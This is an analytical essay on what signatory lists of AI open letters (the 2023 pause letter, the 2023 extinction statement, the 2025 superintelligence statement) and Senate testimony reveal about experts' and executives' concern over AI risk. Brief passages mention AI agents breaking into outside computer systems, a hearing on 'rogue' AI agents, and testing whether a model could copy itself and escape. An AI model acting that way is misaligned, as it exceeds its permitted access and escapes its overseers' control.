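A few hoaxes barely affect a list of 30,000 signatures, but they can badly skew a count of the company leaders on it. Altman's false signature made it look as if the head of OpenAI wanted his own company to stop. A reader who believed it would have counted one head of a leading AI company among the signatories, when there were none.

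### Signers from the AI companies

*List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an anonymous blog's copy of the list from late March, has 1,341 entries, including some duplicates. Three people gave their employer as DeepMind, four as Google, three as Meta, and seven or eight as Microsoft (one man appears as both a current and a former employee). Nobody listed OpenAI or Anthropic. These counts are rough, because many signers gave no employer and the institute had not checked every name. But The Decoder also found three DeepMind researchers, and *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) reported that nobody from OpenAI had signed.

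The ten people from DeepMind, Google and Meta made up less than 1% of the list. They were mostly engineers and research scientists, and one of the three at DeepMind, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not sign. The AI chief executives who signed, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, ran smaller companies. Elon Musk signed as head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, and had not yet announced xAI.

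A pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have affected OpenAI first. Musk was already feuding with the company, as Semafor pointed out, and Mostaque's firm competed with it. Neither had to ask his own staff to stop work on a leading model. An OpenAI employee who signed would have been publicly asking their employer to halt its most important project. An engineer at another large technology company signed under his own name but would speak to WIRED for *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* only anonymously, because he was not authorised to talk to the media.

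The absence of OpenAI staff from the letter's signatories is poor evidence that they were unworried. Altman had said earlier that year that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us", as Mathews noted. Two months after the letter, he signed a one-sentence statement on extinction that did not call for a pause (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

Only ten people signed from companies with many thousands of employees. Without assumptions about those who didn't sign, the share of staff who wanted a pause could be anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading labs signed a request for tools to slow AI development if necessary. Employees' opinions may have changed in those three years, but the request and the risk of signing it had also changed.

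### What signers told two students

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know whether the signatories agreed with the letter. For a course project in spring 2023, they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory from MIT, whom they expected to be able to reach. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (26%). They interviewed 21 signatories, and others filled in a written form. Of the contributors whose jobs they describe, most were academics and none worked at a frontier AI company.

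Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and few agreed with most of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter, although James Koppel, a software engineer, thought that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humanity was reason enough not to build it.

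These signatories all thought that AI companies were moving too fast, and they signed to get the attention of companies, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, wanted regulators to act and expected a thousand signatures to achieve nothing by themselves. Others wanted to reach the public. Joe Kwon, a researcher at MIT, would have been happy with more attention to risks and regulation even if the moratorium failed.

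The dangers they had in mind varied just as much. Some talked about systems that nobody can interpret or reliably direct. Others worried about misinformation, fraud, people becoming attached to chatbots, job losses, or a few companies gaining more power than most governments.

Struckman and Kupiec warn that these views come only from people who signed, which leaves out anyone who opposed the letter's caution and anyone who shared it but disliked the proposed solution or the reasoning. The students also admit that their sample was tiny and had "unabashed sampling bias". Signers who felt uneasy about the letter may have been the most eager to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in late April, after critics had attacked the letter for weeks, so some signers may have played down how much they had agreed with it.

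Statements from outside the study suggest this is only part of the explanation. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told WIRED in the first days after the letter appeared that he did not agree with everything in it and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. Mostaque wrote on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from working on more powerful models. Musk did not think anyone would agree to a pause either, according to Fortune (2023).

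### What a signature shows

A genuine signature shows that the person preferred signing to not signing. People compare the good they expect a letter to do with the drawbacks of signing it, which include seeming to endorse the parts they reject. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, told Kupiec that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that he had weighed it up and found that on average it matched his beliefs.

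Suppose a researcher gives the letter five points for drawing attention to the speed of AI development, then takes off one because six months seems unrealistic and two because the talk of losing control seems overblown. The total is two, so she signs, although she agrees with only one of the three ideas. A colleague at OpenAI has the same opinions, but signing would damage his career, so he takes off another four points. His total is minus two, and he does not sign. Anyone reading the list of signatories would think the two disagreed about AI.

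Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the institute to remove his name a day after signing, as scientists argued over the best demands to make. He nevertheless told WIRED that he feared the industry was in a "move fast and break things" phase.

The list is therefore reasonable evidence that many experts thought AI development was too fast, since this was the only belief all of Struckman and Kupiec's contributors shared. It is much weaker evidence that they expected humans to lose control of AI. A journalist who counts every signer as someone who fears extinction will overstate how common that fear was among them.

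### Worried people who did not sign

Some people who didn't sign the letter were also worried about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. He still thought a pause made no sense, because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", as Fortune reported. The Center for Data Innovation, a group backed by Google and other technology companies, raised the same objection, warning that a pause would help China, according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023).

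When an interviewer asked Pichai why he could not just email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied that this would mean little if other companies carried on, according to Fortune (2023). Someone with almost any level of concern could give that answer. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, also thought a pause could not work, but he called debating extinction by a superintelligent AI "an absurd use of our time" as well. Of the three men, only Gomez gave a reason that suggests he was less worried than the signers.

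Other critics thought the institute was worried about the wrong things. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the first paper cited in the letter and said the institute had misused it. Her paper was about harms from existing language models, such as the concentration of power and damage to the information people rely on. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that she was one of four experts who objected to how the letter used their work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called the long-term concerns valid but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

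Some of the hostility was towards the institute itself. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* describes objections to its links with longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the distant future. Musk's foundation was also a major donor. Someone could have agreed with the whole letter and still refused to sign it because they distrusted the institute.

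Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, opposed the letter. She found it ironic that the Future of Life Institute wanted to pause models more powerful than GPT-4 while ignoring the problems with GPT-4 itself, including the trauma of badly paid African workers. Winfield had a similar grievance but signed the letter. He told Struckman he was angry that Kenyan content moderators got low pay and no psychological support.

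Critics like these are unlikely to be typical of the people who did not sign. They spoke up because they objected strongly, whereas others may have been busy, indifferent, afraid for their jobs or unaware of the letter. Interviews with people who were personally asked to sign and declined would help to separate these reasons. For example, if the institute had asked 1,000 people and 300 had signed, and interviews showed that 40% of the other 700 were as worried as the signers, the list would be missing 280 worried people, nearly as many as the 300 who signed.

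There appears to be no study of people who did not sign the letter. The closest thing is Struckman and Kupiec's conversation with Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft vice president who had not signed. He regretted that his team had released facial recognition software without foreseeing that governments would use it against their citizens, and he agreed with the signers that the industry needed to change its culture. Struckman and Kupiec do not report why he had not signed.

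Struckman and Kupiec's questionnaire would work for a larger study with few changes. People who declined to sign could answer it as easily as those who signed, for example by rating whether a moratorium is necessary and whether AI is likely to do more good than harm. The institute would have to share the names of the people it approached, and those people would have to reply. Of the 143 people Struckman and Kupiec emailed, 106 did not contribute, and nearly all of them had already been willing to take a public position. Employees who stayed silent to protect their jobs would probably be harder to reach.

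## Two statements on extinction and superintelligence, 2023 and 2025

No head of a leading AI company signed the pause letter, and many of its signatories disagreed with much of it. The organisers of two later statements kept each to a single sentence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement on human extinction, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. None of the three company heads signed it.

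### The extinction sentence of May 2023

Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is 22 words long and does not commit them to any action. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He thought a long list of proposals would dilute the message. He also told Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details".

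More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction statement by its release on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and so avoided the hoax signatures that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter.

The center sorted signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group included philosophers, physicists, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes. It also included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, but the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, were listed as scientists. Anyone who used the "AI Scientists" label to find out what researchers think would therefore be counting two of the three chief executives.

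An archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) from the day after its release lists at least 33 signatories from Google DeepMind, 15 from OpenAI and 10 from Anthropic. These 58 people included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, six of Anthropic's co-founders, and many research scientists and software engineers. Two months earlier, three people from DeepMind and apparently none from the other two companies had signed the pause letter. Hendrycks called the new statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

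Nobody from Meta signed, although Hendrycks said that "we asked many Meta employees to sign", Thai PBS World reported. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared computing's Turing Award with them, did not. Some people who wanted more caution also did not sign. The Decoder noted that Gary Marcus, who had just urged the US Senate to regulate AI more heavily, was absent. Elon Musk had not signed by the release date, although he had warned about AI for years and Hendrycks had invited him.

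### The prohibition of October 2025

The second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Its preamble lists worries that range from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction. Stuart Russell, who signed both statements, said the proposal was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*).

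TIME reported that more than 700 people had signed when the Future of Life Institute announced the statement on 22 October. It had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month, and the institute's counter has since reached 134,015. The institute filters out spam and duplicates, checks names by email, and has a member of its vetting team review them. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time with Prince Harry, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

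Leo Gao was the only current OpenAI employee on the list at launch. The Future of Life Institute later counted how many current employees of each of eight AI companies had signed. The table shows its figures for four of those companies alongside the archived list from 2023.

| Company | Staff who signed in 2023 | Staff who signed in 2025 | Did the head of the company sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | at least 33 | 5 | 2023 only |
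| OpenAI | at least 15 | 4 | 2023 only |
| Anthropic | at least 10 | 6 | 2023 only |
| Meta | none | none | neither |

No other corporate leader at the first three companies signed in 2025. The institute also found no signers at xAI or at two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Peng Zhang, chief executive of a third Chinese company, Z.ai, did sign.

The figure for Meta is uncertain. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, an October 2025 newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, mentions Meta researchers among the signers. They may have left the company before the later count, or one of the two reports may be wrong. In any case, the total for the three companies whose heads signed in 2023 fell from at least 58 to 15, although all three had grown in the meantime.

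### What signing would have cost

The obvious difference between the two statements is what their signatories called for. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the 2023 sentence as a statement of principle, "very obviously not a pause" and not a call for any particular law. He considers the 2025 statement more prescriptive, but narrower than the pause letter because it would let companies keep building ordinary AI.

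Signing even that narrower demand would have meant Altman asking governments to outlaw his company's main goal. He has called OpenAI a "superintelligence research company", and in September 2025 he said superintelligence could arrive within five years, according to Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*. In 2023 he had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he then signed the one-sentence extinction statement, which had no technical detail. Meyer thought this lack of detail strongly appealed to Altman and Amodei because it left their future options open.

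Their employees faced a different risk. An OpenAI engineer who signed in 2023 was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, while one who signed in 2025 was opposing the company's plans without the protection of a senior colleague's support. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that someone at a top AI company would have signed but feared the professional consequences. Executives who decline to sign can therefore make signing riskier for their staff, so the permission filter adds to the effect of the executives' own choice.

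To get round this, Tegmark offered to let employees email him privately and promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did too. Suppose 20 people at one company would each sign if at least nine others did. All 20 could sign together, but none will appear on the public list while each waits for someone else to go first.

People who don't answer to an AI company also declined to sign statements they largely agreed with. Ishual, who helped organise another statement in favour of banning superintelligence, describes their objections in *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*. The organisers had mostly approached safety researchers outside the frontier companies. Some agreed that a ban would be good but refused to sign because they found a term ambiguous, feared that the ban would be permanent, or did not want to move from technical judgements into policy. Others disliked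 exposing themselves in public. Each demand added to a statement is likely to deter some people who are as worried as those who sign.

The comparison is weaker than the survey experiments in which researchers assigned different wordings at random, because organisers write statements with particular signers in mind. One commenter on Ishual's post recalled that the Center for AI Safety spent quite a while on its sentence, and thought it had probably consulted the signers it wanted. If so, the wording may have depended on what the company heads would accept, as well as affecting who signed.

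### Other explanations for the missing signatures

The company heads could have become less worried in the nearly two and a half years between the statements. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the Obsolete newsletter, has documented a change in their tone. In November 2023 Altman told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In a September 2024 essay, the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. Amodei published a long, hopeful essay the following month, partly in response to his reputation as a pessimist.

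But OpenAI was still warning people two weeks after the superintelligence statement came out, when it published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). In passages that Capacity quoted, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and wrote that nobody should deploy one "without being able to robustly align and control them". This is close to the first condition in the superintelligence statement, but OpenAI's rule applies to deploying a system, so the company could keep developing one while it worked out how to control it.

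The other company heads also remained concerned. According to *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei have all said that they would slow down if they could or that they wish there were more time. The post expresses uncertainty about how sincere they are, because they also insist that companies could never coordinate, which is a convenient belief for them.

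Mowshowitz suggests asking the people who signed in 2023 to reaffirm the same sentence, which would test whether their beliefs have changed. If Altman signed it again, a loss of concern about extinction would be an unlikely reason for his absence from the 2025 list. If he refused, a loss of concern would become a better explanation, although he might just have become more careful about what he says.

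There is more evidence that commercial pressure helped deter executives from signing. Tegmark told O'Brien that he sympathised with the chief executives because they feel "an irresistible pressure to keep going" and not let a competitor overtake them. In July 2026, reviewers for the institute's safety index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near certain danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Executives who find their own pledges too restrictive are unlikely to sign a stricter one from an outside group.

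Peng Zhang's signature does not fit this explanation well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* counts Z.ai among the companies racing to build superintelligence. A company behind the leaders may think it has less to lose from a ban, which might even stop them from pulling further ahead. One signature is too little evidence to tell whether this is so.

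Tegmark says that he personally invited all the heads of US frontier companies to sign, though he told O'Brien that he did not expect them to accept, so a lack of invitations does not explain why the American executives were absent. Differences in how people were invited might explain part of the fall in signatures from their staff. In 2023 Hendrycks's group first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then spread through the companies, according to Roose. Employees are probably more likely to sign a statement they hear about from a trusted colleague than one they read about in the news.

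Staff turnover also affects how many signatories a company has. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on policy at OpenAI when he signed the 2023 statement. He also signed the 2025 statement, but he had left the company by then and no longer counted towards its total. If worried employees are more likely to leave, a company's count can fall without anyone changing their mind.

The political climate had also become less favourable. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Joe Biden to discuss regulation. By October 2025 they were dealing with Donald Trump's White House, whose staff wanted fewer limits on AI. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, dismissed the superintelligence statement as a "Stop AI" letter, as Mowshowitz reports. An executive who signed it would have risked annoying the government. But in July 2026 Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed a milder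 request for help building the tools to slow AI down if necessary, according to Fortune. Industry leaders were evidently still willing to sign some statements under Trump, although the risks may have seemed more urgent by then.

Some people had principled reasons to refuse, which were compatible with a great deal of fear about AI. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued that only a worldwide authority could enforce a prohibition, and that such an authority would itself be dangerous. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that humanity should never build superintelligence. He objected to banning it until someone shows that it is safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue under that rule. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the drafters added the conditions to win over people like Ball. A commenter on Tegmark's post favoured global coordination but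 thought that a relatively responsible company should not stop by itself.

### The claim that the warnings are publicity

The executives may even have benefited from signing the 2023 statement. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about the power of AI was good marketing for a chief executive like Altman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, and said it distracted regulators from harms AI was already causing.

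A related theory is that the executives wanted to influence regulation. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. He noted that social media companies had asked for regulation and then got a say when politicians wrote the laws. Altman supported government licences for companies that build the largest models, and a licence that OpenAI can easily afford might keep out a smaller competitor.

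Lovely examined both theories in December 2024. He reasoned that if talk of extinction helps technology companies, their leaders should be among the keenest to spread it, so he looked up what they had said. He found that only Musk, among the current heads of the biggest technology companies, had explicitly called AI a threat to humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven.

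Mark Zuckerberg went further and tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings when they first met in 2014, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz that Lovely cites. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would cause harm with AI. He, at least, seems to have expected such warnings to be bad for business.

Most of the men on Lovely's list did not sign the 2023 statement, and they expressed much less worry in public than the executives who did. Anyone who took Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as typical of technology chief executives would have overestimated how worried the group was. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer both signed, although Nadella, its chief executive, did not.

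The list is strong evidence against an industry-wide publicity campaign. It is weaker evidence that the three men who signed were not seeking publicity, because OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies that had to attract investors and staff, while Nvidia and Apple had little need for attention.

For them, Lovely relies on older statements and private conversations. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI product to advertise then, though a sceptic could say he was about to seek support for a laboratory to deal with that threat. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that they had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant and that the concern was usually genuine. This is a single anonymous source, who may well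 want to defend friends and colleagues.

Lovely also points out that Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed Senate Bill 1047, a Californian proposal for binding safety rules, and he takes this as a sign that the industry does not really want regulation. But an executive who hoped to shape the rules would also oppose a law that somebody else had written. The softer tone that Altman and Amodei adopted as their companies grew is just as ambiguous. It counts against the idea that warnings sell products, since the two men should then have issued more of them, but it fits the idea that warnings mainly help a young company raise its first billions, since they would then have stopped once they no longer needed warnings for that purpose.

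### What each account predicts

The rival accounts of an executive's motives make surprisingly similar predictions about the two statements.

| Motive | 2023 sentence | 2025 prohibition | What else the executive would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried enough to accept a prohibition | signs | signs | support other strict limits |
| Worried, but puts the company first | signs | declines | keep warning and back milder measures |
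| Was worried, but no longer is | signs | declines | sound calm by late 2025 |
| Wants publicity | signs | declines | warn when it attracts money or attention |
| Wants to shape regulation | signs | declines | support licences and resist other people's laws |
| Was never worried | declines | declines | play the danger down |

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the 2023 statement but declined to sign the 2025 one, which rules out only the accounts in the top and bottom rows. OpenAI's warning in November 2025 is some evidence that worry had not disappeared there. Distinguishing the remaining accounts requires evidence beyond the two lists of signatories, such as what the executives say in private or what they give up for safety.

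The lists of signatories are weak evidence of motives, as some made-up probabilities show. Suppose an observer thinks a chief executive is equally likely to be sincerely worried or merely seeking publicity. A worried executive has a 90% chance of signing the 2023 sentence, and a publicity seeker has an 80% chance. If the executive signs, the probability that he is sincere rises from 50% to only 53%, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8).

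Suppose that a worried executive has a 10% chance of signing the 2025 prohibition, and a publicity seeker only 2%. A signature would raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to 83%, but a refusal would lower it only to 48%, because nearly everyone refuses. A statement that is risky to sign can therefore reveal much about the few who sign it but almost nothing about the rest. By this reasoning, the 15 employees who signed in 2025 gave better evidence of their sincerity than their chief executives did in 2023, but they are a tiny and unusual part of the staff.

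## Legislative hearings and who is invited to testify

Executives can choose whether to sign an open letter, but they need an invitation to testify before the US Congress. Witnesses make short statements and then answer lawmakers' questions in public, sometimes under oath. Few other settings let anyone press the head of an AI company for an answer. What the public learns depends on whom the committee invites, who accepts and what the lawmakers ask.

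### How committees choose witnesses

The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) describes how Senate committees usually choose witnesses. Staff draw up a list of possible witnesses and often interview them, and the chair then sends formal invitations. Most committees try to include a range of views, but they may invite only witnesses who share the same view. On every Senate committee except Appropriations, the minority party can demand at least one day of hearings with witnesses it chooses. It rarely invokes this rule because the two parties normally settle the list informally.

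The witness list can still be lopsided. For a May 2025 House hearing on AI regulation, it included the US Chamber of Commerce and a free-market think tank, which both warned against regulation, and one witness for the Democrats, according to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*.

Congressional staff often know what a witness thinks before they send the invitation, so they can deliberately choose witnesses for their opinions, whereas survey organisers try to avoid even accidental selection of this kind. If 10 of 100 available experts want strict limits on AI, a chair can fill a panel of five with them or leave them all out. The share of alarmed witnesses on a panel is therefore almost no evidence of the share of alarmed experts.

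The Congressional Research Service notes that most people invited to testify accept, since a hearing is a chance to publicise their views. A committee can subpoena someone who refuses, which legally requires them to appear, but only with the approval of the chair or a majority of members, depending on its rules. The minority party cannot issue a subpoena by itself. In August 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, House Democrats wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath. They had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

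Witnesses have less control over what they say than signatories of a letter. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee (2026) offered Jensen Huang of Nvidia five minutes for a statement, followed by questions from any senator who attended. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, and an honest answer can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A company witness also speaks for an employer. Mark Muro, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, began his testimony in March 2026 by saying his views were personal, which a chief executive could hardly do.

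### Who testified

These are the witnesses at five Senate hearings on AI between 2023 and 2026.

| Hearing | Subject | Company witnesses | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023 | Rules for AI | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM | Gary Marcus, emeritus professor at New York University |
| Judiciary subcommittee, July 2023 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal; Stuart Russell, professor at Berkeley |
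| Commerce Committee, May 2025 | Winning the AI race | Altman; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD; Michael Intrator, chief executive of the computing provider CoreWeave | none |
| Banking Committee, June 2026 | Innovation, affordability and American dominance | none | Mike Flynn, Information Technology Industry Council; David Feith, Hudson Institute; Will Rinehart, American Enterprise Institute; Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute |
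| Homeland Security subcommittee, September 2026 | Attacks by "rogue" AI agents | Kurt Gaudette, senior vice president of the cybersecurity firm Dragos | Chris Painter, president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research; Paul Ohm, law professor at Georgetown; Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project |

Frontier AI companies filled only three of the 19 witness places, each time with a chief executive, and Altman filled two of those three. None of the nine witnesses at the two 2026 hearings worked for a frontier company, though METR and Apollo Research test the companies' models and Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. No current scientist or engineer from a frontier company testified at any of the five hearings, so the hearings add nothing to the little that is known about their views.

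The only published count of witnesses on AI among the sources here is in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), which covers the six hearings that the Judiciary subcommittee held under the title "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Leach listed the 21 witnesses with their employers and sorted them into interest groups such as the technology industry, academia, media, government and civil society. She then looked for recurring ideas in the testimony.

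Leach concludes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point gives the industry's share as ten out of sixteen. Her own list has 21 witnesses, eight of whom (38%) belong only to the technology industry. Including academics and researchers with industry ties, and people who had left the industry, raises the total to 13 (62%). She assigned nobody to civil society alone. Only Altman and Amodei were working for a frontier AI company when they testified.

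Eight of the 21 witnesses testified at hearings about journalism or faked election videos, where extinction was not an obvious topic. A count of how many of the 21 mentioned it would therefore reflect the committee's choice of topics as well as the witnesses' beliefs.

Private meetings have the same selection problem, and outsiders cannot check what anyone said. In September 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, invited technology executives and others to a closed AI Insight Forum. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted only three researchers, ethicists or advocates among them. One of the three was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so a count that excluded people from AI companies would give two. Another was Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who predicted that many chief executives would act as "talking heads" for their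 policy and communications teams. If she was right, even a complete transcript would mostly contain the companies' positions.

### What company witnesses said about catastrophe

At the May 2023 hearing, Altman discussed his fears about AI only after some prompting. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, read out Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus told the senators that Altman had still not revealed his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways, but he did not mention extinction in that answer, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*.

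Later in the session, a senator asked Altman what rules he would write. He proposed creating an agency to license the most capable models and requiring safety tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape. Someone who read only his answer about jobs would think he was much less worried than this answer suggests.

The written version of Altman's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, which OpenAI dates to 22 June 2023, has headings on privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. None mentions extinction or loss of control, although he had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction three weeks earlier. An omission from a prepared statement is therefore poor evidence of what the witness believes.

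Amodei raised the subject himself in July 2023, warning that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. His written testimony also discussed the possibility that a powerful and autonomous AI could threaten humanity.

Montgomery mainly wanted to keep regulation narrow. She told the senators that IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. Her view on policy doesn't show how likely she thought a catastrophe was.

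Optimistic testimony can be just as hard to interpret. Leach reports that Russell told the July 2023 hearing that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Russell had helped write the pause letter and had signed the statement on extinction, but the figure alone would make him sound like an enthusiast.

### Whether the subject explains the testimony

Altman's second appearance, in May 2025, was at a hearing about competition with China. He and the three other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift for some industry leaders, including Altman. When the chair, Ted Cruz, asked whether the United States was still ahead of China, Altman said it was, but not by much, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

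In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of opposing all meaningful regulation and acting as if AI had no major downsides, not even unemployment. He thought Altman himself had changed. But the hearing's topic could explain some of the difference, since a witness at a hearing on how to win a race will naturally get questions about winning it.

Since 2023, Donald Trump had also replaced Joe Biden as president, Republicans had taken control of the Senate, and OpenAI now had more to lose from a licensing system. To separate the effect of the hearing's subject from the effects of these changes, one would need Altman's testimony on both subjects in both periods.

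| | Hearing on safety | Hearing on competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, under Biden | proposed licences and described his fears | no testimony |
| 2025–26, under Trump | declined to appear | urged a hands-off approach |

The hearings differed in both subject and date, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from each. Altman's statements outside hearings help a little. Stanciuc (2026), *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reports that in June 2026 he urged lawmakers to reject a requirement for government approval before a model's release and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department. His retreat from licensing was evidently more than a response to Cruz's choice of topic.

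Altman was still worried about catastrophe. In September 2026 he described two ways AI could go very badly, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). Anyone who judged how worried he was from his 2025 testimony would have been misled, even if they had understood his policy position correctly.

Brad Smith's testimony allows a second comparison, with the same weakness. In September 2023 he told the Judiciary subcommittee that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure needed "safety brakes", and he supported licences for advanced models. In May 2025 he joined Altman in asking for light-touch regulation. Both executives shifted in the same direction, but the change in hearings may explain this, since both had testified in the same earlier series and then in the same later one.

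However, company witnesses testifying on the same subject can give quite different impressions of the danger. At the September 2023 hearing, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, sat on the same panel as Smith and dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as "science fiction". He also said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", a phrase Leach cites as an example of industry witnesses treating AI as inevitable.

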